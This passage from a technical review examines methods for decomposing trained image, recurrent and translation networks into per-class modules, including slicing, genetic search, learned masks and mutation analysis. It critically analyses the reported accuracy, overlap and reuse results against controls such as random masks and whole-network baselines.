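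For ResNet-32 on ImageNet, backtracking raises top-1 accuracy from 20.8% to 29.4%, although the index is 0.71 both with and without it. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest confidence, rises from 21.2% to 53.6%. Without backtracking, the right class almost never ranked second to fifth. The confidence values below the highest one seem to have been useless for ranking the classes, perhaps because many modules gave the same value. Removing a few units near the output might have fixed this, but Pan and Rajan do not investigate it.

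### Weights shared across time

Recurrent networks process sequences such as sentences. As Sun and Guyon explain, a recurrent network takes one item at a time and feeds its previous output, the hidden state, back in along with the next item. In the plainest version, called vanilla, the hidden state at step t is

h_t = f(W·x_t + U·h_(t−1) + b)

where x_t is the current item. The weights W and U and the bias b are the same at every step. Vanilla networks have trouble retaining information over long sequences. Two improved designs, the LSTM and the GRU, add gates, which are small trained networks that control what to store and what to forget.

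A unit may matter for a class at the second word of a sentence and not at the seventh, but deleting its weights removes it from both. Imtiaz and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with this:

- The rolled version ignores time. With 100 training examples of ten steps each, it treats a unit's values as 1,000 separate observations and makes one decision, which applies at every step.
- The unrolled version gives each step its own copy of the weights and prunes each copy using only the values from that step.

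The unrolled version treats the weights at each time step as separate, much as the convolutional method does at each spatial position, but it also stores a copy of the weights for every step. With ten steps, a module that drops a fifth of the weights in each copy has eight times as many recurrent weights as the original model.

Most recurrent networks also use tanh or sigmoid activations, which are rarely exactly zero, so there is no clear line between units that fire and units that don't. Imtiaz and colleagues instead take the absolute value of each unit's output, discard outliers, and compare the average on examples of the target class with the average on examples of other classes. They remove units with a lower average on the target class, starting with the largest difference, and stop at 20% because the modules began to fail beyond that point. They don't use a separate restoring step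 for these activations, since units that respond about equally to both sets mostly survive.

Absolute values make sense because a tanh output of −1 transmits as strong a signal as +1, but they discard the sign, which may be what distinguishes the classes. A unit that averages 0.8 on verbs and −0.9 on all other words separates them almost perfectly. But the rule gives the unit a difference of −0.1 and marks it for removal from the verb module.

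An LSTM or GRU can be sliced by judging each gate by its own activity, or by judging each unit by its hidden state and removing it from all the gates together. Imtiaz and colleagues found similar losses with both methods and report only the second.

### Tags, intents and languages

The experiments cover 60 networks, which combine three cell types (vanilla, LSTM and GRU), one to four recurrent layers, and five arrangements of inputs and outputs. In the first four arrangements, the modules correspond to classes in the usual sense, such as the topic of a mathematics question or the part of speech of a word. When a network produces several outputs, the method examines one output step at a time, so a sentence counts as an example of "verb" at step 2 only if its second word is a verb.

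The fifth arrangement is an encoder-decoder network, which takes in a whole English sentence before producing a translation. One network translates into French, German and Italian, and the split gives one module per output language. These modules produce sentences instead of yes-or-no answers, so Imtiaz and colleagues do not merge the unwanted outputs. They score each language pair separately with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. This test is easier than classification in one respect, because it involves no vote between the French and German modules.

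Each row of the table shows the average change from the original model across 12 networks, or across 36 combinations of network and language for translation.

| Task | Inputs and outputs | Rolled | Unrolled | Jaccard index with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a mathematics question | One to one | −0.17 points | – | 0.75 |
| Intent of a request | Many to one | −1.24 points | −0.19 points | 0.85–0.86 |
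| Toxicity labels for a comment | One to many | −22.92 points | −0.51 points | 0.86 |
| Part of speech of each word | Many to many | −78.82 points | −1.54 points | 0.83 |
| Translation from English | Encoder-decoder | +0.10 BLEU | −0.21 BLEU | 0.79–0.80 |

Imtiaz and colleagues quote an overall loss of 0.6 points, which combines the rolled result for the first task with the unrolled results for the next three. On the same basis, vanilla networks lose 1.2 points on average, GRUs 0.3 and LSTMs 0.2. The small gain in translation is not reliable, because it depends on three of the 36 results, each a gain of more than 2 BLEU. The other 33 add up to a net loss.

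The rolled version fails at tagging words, losing 75 to 85 points in all 12 networks. Imtiaz and colleagues attribute this to it losing track of which label belongs to which step. The translation results support this explanation. The rolled version works there even though the network also produces many outputs, because the output language stays the same for the whole sentence, whereas the part of speech changes from word to word. Pruning therefore succeeds for tagging only when each module has separate weights for each step, which the original network never had.

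How much the recurrent modules differ from one another is again unknown, since the index compares them only with the original model. Imtiaz and colleagues warn that a high index would mean the modules merely replicate the model, yet they describe modules with an average index of 0.82 or 0.83 as "significantly different" from it. The stopping rule largely determines that value, because it limits removal to about a fifth of the network, which leaves the index near 0.8. Two modules that each keep 83% of the network must have an index of at least 0.66 with each other, and random masks of that size would have an index of 0.71. Imtiaz and colleagues also did not remove a random fifth of each network for comparison, so the small losses may mean only that these networks work nearly as well without a fifth of their weights.

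## Finding modules by search, learned masks and mutation

Search methods use accuracy to choose which parts of the network to keep. They try a mask, measure how well the resulting modules classify, and change the mask to improve the score. Slicing methods instead choose parts by which units activate, and measure accuracy only after cutting. Kingetsu and colleagues used search in 2021, training masks over individual weights. A group at Beihang University in Beijing then built three tools on the same principle, CNNSplitter, GradSplitter and SeaM.

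Activity is an imperfect guide to a unit's importance because a unit can fire strongly and still have little effect on the answer. In *NeuSemSlice*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked the units of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 by their average output over the whole dataset, then silenced them a tenth at a time. Silencing the third tenth hurt accuracy more than silencing the second. Ranking units separately for each class worked better, and silencing a class's top tenth sharply reduced accuracy on that class. Activity therefore gives some information about which units a class needs, but ranking units by activity is unreliable.

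### A genetic search over kernels

Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced CNNSplitter in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*. CNNSplitter keeps or drops whole kernels, so a candidate module is a list of bits, one per kernel. VGG16 has 4,224 kernels, which gives 2^4224 possible modules per class. For ten classes, there are 10 × 2^4224 candidates (a number with 1,273 digits) if each class is considered separately, and 2^42240 combinations if all ten modules are chosen together.

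CNNSplitter therefore first groups the kernels. It runs training images of a class through the network, adds up the values in each kernel's feature map, and averages these sums over the images to get the kernel's importance for that class. It sorts the kernels in each layer by importance and divides them into 10 groups, or 100 if the layer has at least 256 kernels. Each group gets one bit. With VGG16's usual layer widths, this makes 940 bits, which still leaves about 10^283 candidates per class.

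The search itself is a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection:

1. CNNSplitter creates 100 candidates for each class. It first tests how much accuracy each layer loses as it drops up to 90% of the layer's kernels. The first candidates drop 10–50% of the groups in sensitive layers and 50–90% in the others.
2. It combines candidates into composed models, one candidate per class, and scores each composed model as 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × difference. The difference is the average of 1 − J over all pairs of modules, where J is their Jaccard index. A candidate receives the best score of any composed model it belongs to.
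3. It selects 50 parents per class by score, swaps parts of their lists to make 100 new candidates, and flips each bit with a probability of 0.1.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 200 times.

Choosing one of 100 candidates for each of ten classes gives 10^20 composed models, far too many to score, so CNNSplitter tests candidates on a few classes at a time and builds larger models only from the best combinations. It includes the difference term because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the easiest way to get high accuracy is to let every module keep every kernel.

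The experiments used SimCNN, a plain network of 13 convolutional layers, and ResCNN, a network with shortcuts. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains photographs of digits in house numbers. In the 2022 paper, the SVHN networks were trained on only the digits 0 to 4. The 2023 follow-up reports the same accuracies without mentioning this restriction. In the table, overlap is 1 minus the published difference, and the last column is p/(2 − p), where p is the fraction of kernels kept.

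| Network | Original accuracy | Composed accuracy | Kernels kept | Overlap | Overlap of random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.77% | 86.07% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 95.41% | 93.85% | 53% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.41% | 85.64% | 58% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 95.06% | 93.52% | 54% | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The average loss is 2.89 points. Qi and colleagues take the average difference of 0.58 to mean that the modules really differ, but random masks of the same size would differ by 0.60. In all four networks, the modules share slightly more than random masks would, even though the search rewards less sharing.

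This could mean that the classes need many of the same kernels, but it could also come from the search. The starting candidates keep more of some layers than of others, which raises the overlap expected by chance. The mutation step also flips about 94 of the 940 bits in every new candidate. Without selection, that rate would soon turn any mask into a random half of the groups, and the finished modules keep close to half of the groups. A near-chance overlap from such a search is therefore weak evidence about the network.

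Although CNNSplitter is described as a search, it also depends heavily on activity. It groups kernels by importance, measured from feature-map activity, and uses a pruning test to choose the genetic algorithm's starting candidates. On SimCNN with CIFAR-10, the search succeeded only with both steps, when the composed model reached 86.07% accuracy. Accuracy was 37.02% with importance groups but random starting candidates, 36.50% with random groups, and 27.54% without grouping. ResCNN depended less on grouping, reaching 72.71% on the same images without it.

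### Masks and heads trained together

GradSplitter, which Qi and colleagues added in 2023, replaces the genetic algorithm with gradient descent, the same procedure of small repeated adjustments used to train the network. The original weights stay fixed. Each kernel in each module has an adjustable number, and the module keeps the kernel if the number is positive. During the search, GradSplitter multiplies the kernel's feature map by 1 if the number is positive and by 0 otherwise.

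A switch of this kind is hard to train with gradient descent. A small change in the underlying number usually doesn't flip the switch, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to adjust the number. GradSplitter uses a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator. When computing adjustments, it ignores the switch, limits the gradient to between −1 and 1, and applies it directly to the underlying number.

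Masking alone doesn't give a usable yes-or-no answer about whether an image belongs to a class. Qi and colleagues found that a network masked for class i can give class i the highest score whatever the image shows. Pan and Rajan met the same problem after their first step and restored weights to fix it. GradSplitter instead adds a head, a small trained network that turns the masked model's scores into one probability. For ten classes, the head has a layer of ten units and a single output unit, for a total of 121 parameters.

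The search adjusts all ten masks and all ten heads together to lower

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × fraction of kernels kept

where the cross-entropy measures the gap between the composed model's output and the correct label. It trains only the heads for five rounds, because randomly initialised heads would give the masks bad guidance. After that it alternates between five rounds on masks and heads together and two rounds on heads alone, for 145 rounds in total.

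On the same four networks, GradSplitter loses an average of 0.58 points with modules that keep 36.88% of the kernels. The results range from a loss of 1.33 points for ResCNN on CIFAR-10 to a gain of 0.26 for SimCNN on SVHN. Qi and colleagues also split 60 weaker networks that they had trained on uneven samples of the two datasets. These lost an average of 0.40 points with modules that kept 44% of the kernels, and 55 of the 60 lost less than one point. The largest drop was from 84.33% to 81.31%. Qi and colleagues then used the modules to repair weak networks and build new ones.

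One of the GradSplitter settings happens to supply the baseline of ten complete copies. Raising the weight on size from 0.1 to 1.0 for SimCNN on CIFAR-10 made the search cut kernels so abruptly that accuracy collapsed. GradSplitter selects modules by accuracy first, so it returned modules that still had every kernel, presumably from the opening rounds. These ten full copies with trained heads scored 89.66%, against 89.77% for the original model. At the usual weight, modules with 41.22% of the kernels scored 88.90%, so removing nearly three fifths of the kernels lowered accuracy by about three quarters of a point compared with the full copies. This is a much better result than the copies, but the comparison doesn't include a measure of how much GradSplitter's modules overlap, and GradSplitter's loss no longer rewards differences between them, so ten masks of this size could be almost identical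 or share very little.

Qi and colleagues suggest that GradSplitter beats CNNSplitter because it keeps more kernels in the first six layers and fewer in the last seven. Early layers respond to general features that all the classes can use, and later layers respond to features of particular classes. This explanation is plausible, but GradSplitter also has trained heads, whereas CNNSplitter compares the raw score that each module gives its own class. Without a version of CNNSplitter that has trained heads, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better masks.

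### Why dropping kernels shrinks a module

A kernel is a slice of a layer's weight table, so a module can leave it out altogether. This also removes the kernel's feature map and the part of every kernel in the next layer that would have processed that map. In one of VGG16's late layers, 512 kernels each take 512 feature maps as input through 3 by 3 windows, which requires 2,359,296 weights. If a module keeps 256 kernels in this layer and 256 in the one before, the table shrinks to 589,824 weights, a quarter of its original size. Where a shortcut adds the outputs of two layers, CNNSplitter gives both layers the same bits so that their feature maps still match.

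After half the weights are zeroed at scattered positions, the table still has all 2,359,296 entries. The computer stores the zeros and multiplies by them unless a special library skips them. Pan and Rajan's convolutional modules, which keep every kernel, have the same problem.

A smaller module does not always need proportionally less computation. GradSplitter's modules keep 37% of the kernels but need 47% of the original model's arithmetic, because early layers work on larger feature maps and GradSplitter keeps more of those layers. Ten such modules together need about 4.7 times the arithmetic of the original model. Qi and colleagues report that a composed model takes 28.6% less time than the original, but only when the modules run in parallel.

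### One mask for a chosen problem

SeaM, introduced in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), builds a module for a chosen target problem, such as recognising one class or telling five related classes apart, rather than one for every class. It trains one mask over individual weights and one head for that problem. The loss again adds the cross-entropy to the fraction of weights kept, and the two terms count equally in most of the experiments.

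Each of the first four rows of the table covers a set of yes-or-no problems, one for each class. In the fifth row, each problem is telling apart the five classes in one of CIFAR-100's 20 official groups, such as five kinds of flower. The last row uses 64 groups of ImageNet classes, with 2 to 119 classes in each.

| Network and target problem | Weights kept | Original accuracy | Accuracy with SeaM |
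|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, one class of CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 96.50% | 97.12% |
| VGG16, one class of CIFAR-100 | 9.6% | 86.82% | 92.93% |
| ResNet-20, one class of CIFAR-10 | 11.1% | 95.64% | 95.81% |
| ResNet-20, one class of CIFAR-100 | 10.7% | 83.97% | 90.92% |
| ResNet-20, five classes of CIFAR-100 | 14.3% | 68.29% | 82.76% |
| ResNet-50, a group of ImageNet classes | 10.8% | 78.83% | 85.63% |

On average, Qi and colleagues keep 10.11% of the weights and gain 5.85 points. They also ran Pan and Rajan's published modules for ResNet-20 on yes-or-no problems, and those modules kept 81% of the units and lost 7.25 points. They attribute the difference to searching by accuracy directly, whereas the older method relies on activity.

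The gains are less impressive than they look, because the original model seems to have had a harder task. If ResNet-20 classifies 68.29% of images correctly across CIFAR-100's 100 classes, then for an average class it recognises 68.29% of that class's images and wrongly assigns only 0.32% of other images to it. On a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of both kinds of image, it would score (68.29 + 99.68) / 2, or about 83.98%, and the table gives 83.97% for the same network. The original model was therefore almost certainly choosing among all 100 classes in both tests, while its SeaM version chose between two answers or among five.

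Part of the 14-point gain in the five-class test must come from having fewer wrong answers available. The yes-or-no gains have a similar explanation. The original model outputs "yes" only when a class scores higher than 99 others, so it misses many images but produces few false positives. A trained head can output "yes" more readily, which improves the average on a balanced test even if the mask removes nothing. The obvious control is the complete original model with a trained head, but Qi and colleagues compare SeaM only with the original, Pan and Rajan's modules, and networks retrained from scratch.

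SeaM shows that about a tenth of the weights, plus a head, is enough for a small part of the original task. Classes may also share weights, since ResNet-20 needs about 0.03 million weights to recognise one CIFAR-100 class and 0.04 million to tell five apart, while five separate modules would need about 0.15 million. Qi and colleagues likewise suggest that the weights for one more class may already be in the model. The evidence is limited because the five classes in a group resemble each other and the one-class and five-class counts come from different kinds of problem.

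SeaM zeroes scattered weights, so it saves time only with software that skips zeros. Qi and colleagues used one such library, DeepSparse. On average, the necessary arithmetic fell by 74.71%, but running time fell by only 42.41%. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, the reductions were 64.58% and 12.87%.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model inherits fewer defects. Developers often fine-tune a public network, which means training it further on their own images. Attackers can download the same network, design images that fool it, and try them on the fine-tuned version. In tests with two ImageNet networks and five new datasets, such images fooled the fine-tuned network 73% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 16% of the time when SeaM had first removed the weights irrelevant to the new task. Accuracy on normal images fell by about one point.

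In this experiment SeaM removed only about half of the weights, not nine tenths. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing irrelevant weights that carry the defects, but the attacks were designed for one exact network and might fail against any version that differs enough from it. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had a large effect by itself. In ResNet-18, it reduced the rate for ordinary fine-tuning from 79% to 44%, and for SeaM from 19% to 12%. Removing a random half of the weights before fine-tuning would show whether the choice of weights matters.

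### Changing units to see what they do

*Decomposition of Deep Neural Networks into Modules via Mutation Analysis* (Ghanbari, 2024) introduces Incite, which adapts mutation analysis from software testing. In mutation analysis, an engineer makes small deliberate changes to a program and observes the effects. Incite alters the network's units and measures how much each output changes, which gives every unit a contribution score for every output. The module for an output consists of the units with the highest scores for it and the connections among them. To save time on networks with millions of parameters, Incite clusters units instead of analysing each one individually.

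This avoids two weaknesses of the firing rule. Incite doesn't need a clear line between active and inactive units, so it can handle activation functions such as tanh. It also works for regression networks, which output quantities instead of classes. The cut-off between high and low scores still matters. *Mutation-based Modular Decomposition of Deep Neural Networks*, an undergraduate research report by Reynolds and Ghanbari, lists five scores from one layer as 3410, 1238, 809, 303 and 248. They tried to make Incite pick the best cluster of units instead of the top scorers, but did not get this version working.

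Ghanbari tested 16 networks. The classifiers lost an average of 3.44% accuracy, with 71.76% overlap between modules and a compression ratio of 1.89. The regression networks' error rose by an average of 18.56%, with 80.14% overlap and a compression ratio of 1.83.

If the ratio compares the original model with one module, a classifier's module keeps about 53% of the original. Two random masks of that size would have a Jaccard index of 0.36. If overlap means the share of one module that also appears in the other, random masks would give 0.53. The observed 0.72 is well above both. Units with a strong effect on one output evidently tend to have a strong effect on others, as one would expect if the classes rely on the same parts of the network. Incite also picks units by their effect in the intact network rather than by how well the finished modules work together, so its overlap is better evidence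 about the original model than CNNSplitter's.

*DeepArc* and *NeuSemSlice* divide a network for maintenance. They do not aim for one module per class or test whether classes have separate parts. DeepArc (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2023) groups consecutive layers that represent the similarities between inputs in nearly the same way, so that engineers can prune or retrain a few layers. Ren and colleagues needed to train less than 20% of the neurons on average to repair a weak model or fit adversarial images, and training was 32.85% faster. NeuSemSlice, by Zhou and colleagues, works with single units. It finds the critical units for each class, then merges them into one set for the whole network. It keeps that set when compressing the model, trains it when adapting the model, and freezes it when teaching the model something new. Adapting a model this way meant training 61.49% of the parameters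 on average.

### Whether the search finds parts or makes them

Success with a more powerful search method is weaker evidence about how the original network was organized. GradSplitter trains its masks and heads on the full ten-class task, using the composed model's errors. If the cat and dog modules both give high scores to a picture of a dog, training lowers the cat module's score and raises the dog module's. The finished modules may therefore divide the task in a way that the original model did not.

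A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Suppose h1 and h2 are exact duplicates that output 1 on images of class A and 0 on images of class B. The original scores are

score A = h1 + h2

score B = 2 − h1 − h2

The network uses both units equally for both classes, so it has no separate part for A or B. Suppose the A module keeps only h1 and the B module keeps only h2. The A module's score for A is then 1 on A images and 0 on B images, so a trained head can output "yes" for scores above 0.5. The B module's score for B is 1 on A images and 2 on B images, so its head can output "yes" for scores above 1.5. Each module keeps half of the hidden units, the overlap is 0, and the composed model makes no mistakes. But giving h1 to both modules would produce the same accuracy with an overlap of 1.

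Kingetsu and colleagues found something similar in a real network trained on MNIST. Without a reward for sharing, two modules that each used 10% of the network overlapped by about 0.14. When they split the same model with a loss that also rewarded sharing, two modules of that size together used only 12.2% of the network, an overlap of about 0.64. The modules still worked with this much sharing. All ten reached 96.47% when combined, with an average index of 0.60. A trained network can therefore contain many different sets of workable modules, and the loss determines which set the search returns.

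Heads can also give modules new ability. Kingetsu and colleagues note that their final layer uses all the original scores, which lets a module outperform the original model on its own class. For example, a head can learn that a high score for "truck" is evidence against "car" even when "car" has the highest score. The mask can also add ability, because choosing which weights to keep is a form of training that can turn even random weights into a working classifier.

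Fitting can explain only part of these results. The ten heads in GradSplitter have 1,210 parameters in total and take only the masked models' scores as input, so they cannot recognise a cat if the masked network has lost the information that distinguishes cats. CNNSplitter has no heads and loses only 2.89 points, although it chooses its masks jointly. SeaM trains each mask and head without any other module present, so competition between modules cannot explain its accuracy. If masks and heads could produce any division, there would be little reason to change the weights as well, yet *NeMo* (2025) describes building modularity into training as more effective than splitting a finished model.

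These points show that, for each class, a fairly small subset of the original weights contains enough information about it, but not that the subset belonged to that class before the search. One could test this by training heads on random masks with the same number of kernels in each layer and measuring how much accuracy the chosen masks add. One could also repeat the search from different starting points. If a class has its own part of the network, the searches should find roughly the same kernels, whereas in a network full of duplicates they could find a different module each time.

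## What happens when modules are reused or replaced

The composed accuracies in the previous sections come from modules working alongside all the others from their own network, but the purpose of splitting is to use a module somewhere else. Four studies have tried this with ordinarily trained networks: two by Pan and Rajan, one by Imtiaz and colleagues, and one by Qi and colleagues. To test reuse, all four compare the modules with a network trained from scratch on the chosen classes. The modules do about as well as that network if they come from one model, and usually worse if they come from two.

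### Two classes from one network

In 2020, Pan and Rajan started with the easiest case, running two modules from the same network on the test images of their two classes. They did this for every pair of classes in each dataset, using the network with four hidden layers, and compared each pair of modules with a new network of the same design trained on only those two classes. The modules keep roughly two thirds of the weights, and modules from the same network overlap by 0.53 to 0.55. Across all 180 pairs, the modules score 0.03 points higher on average than the new networks, and they do at least as well in 126.

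The worst result by far is for T-shirts against shirts, where the modules score 52.4% and the new network 84.7%. The modules do slightly better than the new network on shirts against pullovers, 88.0% to 86.1%, even though those two classes also look alike.

The 52.4% also conflicts with the ten-class result for the same network. If the right module has the highest confidence of all ten, it also has higher confidence than any one of the others, so dropping eight modules can correct a mistake but never cause one. The ten classes can be divided into five pairs: T-shirt and shirt, trouser and dress, pullover and coat, sandal and bag, sneaker and ankle boot. The modules' accuracies on these pairs average 86.98%, so their ten-class accuracy cannot be higher than that, yet Pan and Rajan report 87.95%. The 52.4% must therefore come from different modules, a different way of counting votes, or an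 error.

An error is plausible because T-shirt is the first class in its dataset. Across the four datasets, the modules score below the new network in 27 of the 36 pairs that include a first class, but in only 26 of the other 144. The first classes (the digit 0, T-shirts, the letter A and one Japanese character) have nothing obvious in common except their position. The printed procedure for merging unwanted outputs also has a separate branch for the first class.

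For convolutional networks, Pan and Rajan tested six pairs of classes from each dataset. The modules score 6.6 points above the new networks on CIFAR-10, 0.7 below on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 above on the ImageNet subset. The modules' index with the original model is 0.41, 0.63 and 0.75 respectively. The ImageNet subset has only 50 test images per class, so the 1.5-point gain is nine images out of 600.

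The CIFAR-10 gain is larger, but the new networks were weak. They average 89.8% when choosing between two classes, and one reaches only 81.2%. The original model reaches about 87% on the much harder task of choosing among ten. It was also trained on 50,000 images, while each new network was trained on the 10,000 from its two classes. The modules may have scored higher because they came from a better-trained network.

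Imtiaz and colleagues also reused recurrent modules in pairs. On average, the modules scored between 0.02 and 2.44 points below a new network, depending on the task, and their index with the original model was 0.75 to 0.86. For translation, the modules for two of the three output languages beat a new two-language network by 4.40 BLEU.

### Keeping the whole network

A simpler way to get a two-class classifier from a ten-class network is to keep the whole network and ignore the other eight scores. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for frog, 4 for cat and 1 for truck. The original model classifies it as a frog, but if the only choices are cat and truck, the same scores give the right answer. On any two classes, this method is at least as accurate as the original model, because ignoring scores, like dropping modules, cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It needs no splitting or extra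 training, and no more computation than the original.

None of the four studies reports this comparison. It is the natural control for reuse within one network because it gives the same answers as two uncut copies of the network. If the control also beat the new CIFAR-10 networks by 6.6 points, the gain would come from the original training, not from the split. The modules would then need some other advantage to be worth using, such as smaller size, but Pan and Rajan's convolutional modules are not smaller.

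For translation, the control is already in use. A network that translates into three languages can also translate into just two of them, so the gain of 4.40 BLEU mostly measures the effect of training on three languages instead of two. Imtiaz and colleagues note that training on several languages together improves translation.

The same control would help when the modules come from two networks. An engineer could keep both networks whole and compare one network's score for 8 with the other's score for B. Any drop in accuracy would then come from combining the two networks, and any further drop with modules would come from splitting the networks.

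### Classes from two networks

The table gives average results for pairs of classes where each class comes from a different original model. The original models were trained separately, so the modules in a pair share no weights.

| Sources of the two classes | New network | Modules | Loss in points | Share of the original in a module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and letters | 99.4% | 94.0% | 5.36 | about two thirds |
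| Digits and Japanese characters | 99.9% | 91.6% | 8.28 | about two thirds |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 97.4% | 84.7% | 12.7 | 0.41 and 0.63 (index) |
| The same, after an update | 97.4% | 89.8% | 7.63 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 99.8% | 97.3% | 2.46 | about 44% of kernels |

The first two rows come from Pan and Rajan's 2020 study and cover 100 pairs each. Only six of the digit-and-letter pairs match or beat the new network. The same study's base-12 classifier scores 83.40%, compared with 91.45% for a new network.

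Part of the loss in these two rows may be an artefact, because the test code may have mishandled classes with the same number. Both datasets number their classes from 0 to 9, so the digit 3 has the same number as the letter D, and 8 has the same number as I. The ten digit-and-letter pairs with matching numbers lose 25.1 points on average, while the other 90 lose 3.2. With Japanese characters, the losses are 22.5 and 6.7 points. The modules score 56.9% on 8 and I but 98.0% on 8 and J, a difference that the shapes do not explain. The 57.0% for 1 and I is more naturally explained by their similar shapes, although the new network still separates them 96.3% of the time.

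The next two rows come from Pan and Rajan's convolutional study. The paper's text reports a loss of 12.06 points before the update, but the 16 results in its table average 12.7. The update runs each module on images of the other class in the pair. To combine a truck module with a rose module, for example, the developer runs the truck module on roses and the rose module on trucks. One passage says the update removes the units that detect the new class, while another says it repeats tangling identification, which restores units. Either way, the update only switches existing units on or off, so it cannot add a feature that the module's original network never learned.

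These scores may be less impressive than they look. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 has 100. If Pan and Rajan used all of them, as the scores in their same-dataset tests suggest, a program that always chose the CIFAR-10 class would score 90.9%. The updated modules average 89.8%, and only five of the 16 pairs score above 90.9%.

The last row has the smallest loss. Qi and colleagues used GradSplitter modules from their 60 networks trained on uneven samples, with ten networks for each combination of dataset and network design. For each class, they chose the module that performed best on a separate set of images. They ran 300 two-class tests across the three designs.

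They call the modules' accuracy similar to that of the new networks. That is fair in percentage points, since the two differ by only about 2.5, but the modules make about twelve times as many mistakes. Telling a house number from an animal or a vehicle is easy, and the new networks get only about 0.2% of the images wrong, compared with 2.7% for the modules.

Recurrent modules also lose accuracy. Imtiaz and colleagues combined modules from networks with different output arrangements, and therefore from different datasets. Accuracy fell by 6.22 points on average when they combined a module for the topic of a mathematics question with one for a kind of toxic comment, and by 3.25 points when they combined a module for the intent of a request with one for a part of speech.

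### Why confidence does not carry over

Qi and colleagues give two reasons why modules from different networks work badly together: a module was never trained to reject the other network's classes, and separate networks can produce scores on different scales. They observed cases where one model's outputs were always higher than another's, which makes choosing the module with the highest score an unreliable way to find the right class.

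Suppose a developer combines an 8 module from a digit network with a B module from a letter network. On images of its own class, the 8 module gives confidences between 0.60 and 0.80, and the B module between 0.95 and 0.99. When Qi and colleagues repair a weak network, they rescale the new module's output using the range it produces on training images of its own class:

rescaled confidence = (confidence − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

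The table applies this formula to both modules. The first two columns of numbers are the original confidences.

| Image | 8 module | B module | Prediction | 8 module, rescaled | B module, rescaled | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 0.75 | 0.85 | B | 0.75 | −2.50 | 8 |
| A letter B | 0.20 | 0.98 | B | −2.00 | 0.75 | B |
| Second 8 | 0.65 | 0.97 | B | 0.25 | 0.50 | B |

The composed model mistakes the first 8 for a B only because the two modules' confidence scales differ. A confidence of 0.75 is high for the 8 module, while 0.85 is lower than the B module gives to any real B. Rescaling the confidences corrects the mistake without changing either module.

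Rescaling the B module can't fix the second 8. The module gives it a confidence of 0.97, which is typical of a real B, and rescaling keeps confidences in the same order, so this 8 will always rank among the Bs. The letter network was never trained to distinguish Bs from 8s, so it may not have learned the features that separate them. Fixing this requires images of 8s and a way to change the module.

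In the 2021 study's update, showing each module the other class recovered about 5 of the 12.7 lost points, which gives a rough idea of how much the unfamiliar classes matter. The rest could come from mismatched scales, features that the networks never learned, or the splitting itself. Rescaling would have helped to separate these causes, but Pan and Rajan did not try it.

In the house-number tests, more than a third of the loss for one network design comes from the ten pairs that include the cat module. These pairs average 89.8%, while the new networks average 99.3%. Cats are the class that these modules recognise worst within CIFAR-10, so the cat module probably gives many cats a low confidence, which a digit module can exceed even if its own confidence is modest. Resemblance between classes cannot be the reason, because house numbers look nothing like cats. Qi and colleagues put the outputs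 side by side in these tests and do not describe rescaling them as they did for repairs.

Translation modules avoid the problem because their outputs are never compared with each other. Imtiaz and colleagues combined French, German and Italian modules from one network with a Ukrainian module from another. The average score was 31.94 BLEU, close to the 32.12 of a network trained on all four languages. When they replaced the Ukrainian module with an entire small English-to-Ukrainian network, the average was 32.53. But this combination is little more than two translation programs side by side, so it is weak evidence that modules from different networks can work together.

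### Replacing a weak module

Replacing a module should be easier than reusing one across datasets, because the new module usually comes from a network that learned the same classes. In the most successful test, Pan and Rajan trained a digit network on 6,000 images of each digit except 5, for which they used only 500. The network's accuracy was 96.82%. They then split it into modules and replaced the one for the digit 5 with its counterpart from an ordinary digit network, which raised accuracy to 98.66%.

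The gain is real, but it comes from a single trial with a severe fault. A network trained on few examples of a class tends to give that class low scores, so adding a constant to the score for 5 might also have recovered some of the loss, but Pan and Rajan did not test this.

Pan and Rajan's routine swaps were less successful. In the networks with one hidden layer, they replaced one module at a time with the module for the same class from the network with four hidden layers. The deeper networks were more accurate on all four datasets, with 83.63% against 76.02% on the Japanese characters. But by Pan and Rajan's count, only 10 of the 40 swaps helped, and the average swap lowered accuracy by 0.76 points. In their table, only seven results are higher than the accuracy listed before the swap.

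Mismatched scales can explain this failure, because a module that is better on its own may still produce scores that are too high or too low next to those of nine modules from another network. Unfamiliar classes cannot be the cause, since each donor network had learned to tell its class from the same nine others.

Replacing a module with one for a class from another dataset also brings back the problem of unfamiliar classes. When a letter module replaced one of the ten digit modules, the composed model scored 1.62 points below a new network on average. With a Japanese character module, the gap was 5.44 points.

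Pan and Rajan made 30 swaps within a dataset using convolutional modules, and 24 left top-1 accuracy the same or higher, with an average gain of 0.7 points. Every swap on CIFAR-10 helped, raising accuracy from 78.6% to about 80% on average. But the original model had scored 85.3% before the split, so the swaps recovered only part of the accuracy lost in splitting. On CIFAR-100, none of the ten swaps improved accuracy, though one module out of 100 has little influence on overall accuracy.

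They also replaced a CIFAR-10 module with one from CIFAR-100, and report top-1 accuracy 2.5 points higher than that of new networks and top-5 accuracy 7.1 points lower. If they used all the test images, only 100 of the 9,100 came from the CIFAR-100 class, so the top-1 result reflects how well the nine remaining CIFAR-10 modules work and provides almost no evidence about the new one.

Pan and Rajan also tested the gorilla example. They added a person class and a gorilla class to the ImageNet subset and trained a 202-class network, whose modules together reached 26.0% accuracy. Replacing the gorilla module with one from a network that had trained for longer raised this to 27.2%. They report only overall accuracy, so it is unknown whether the repaired model still labels people as gorillas, which was the fault they set out to fix.

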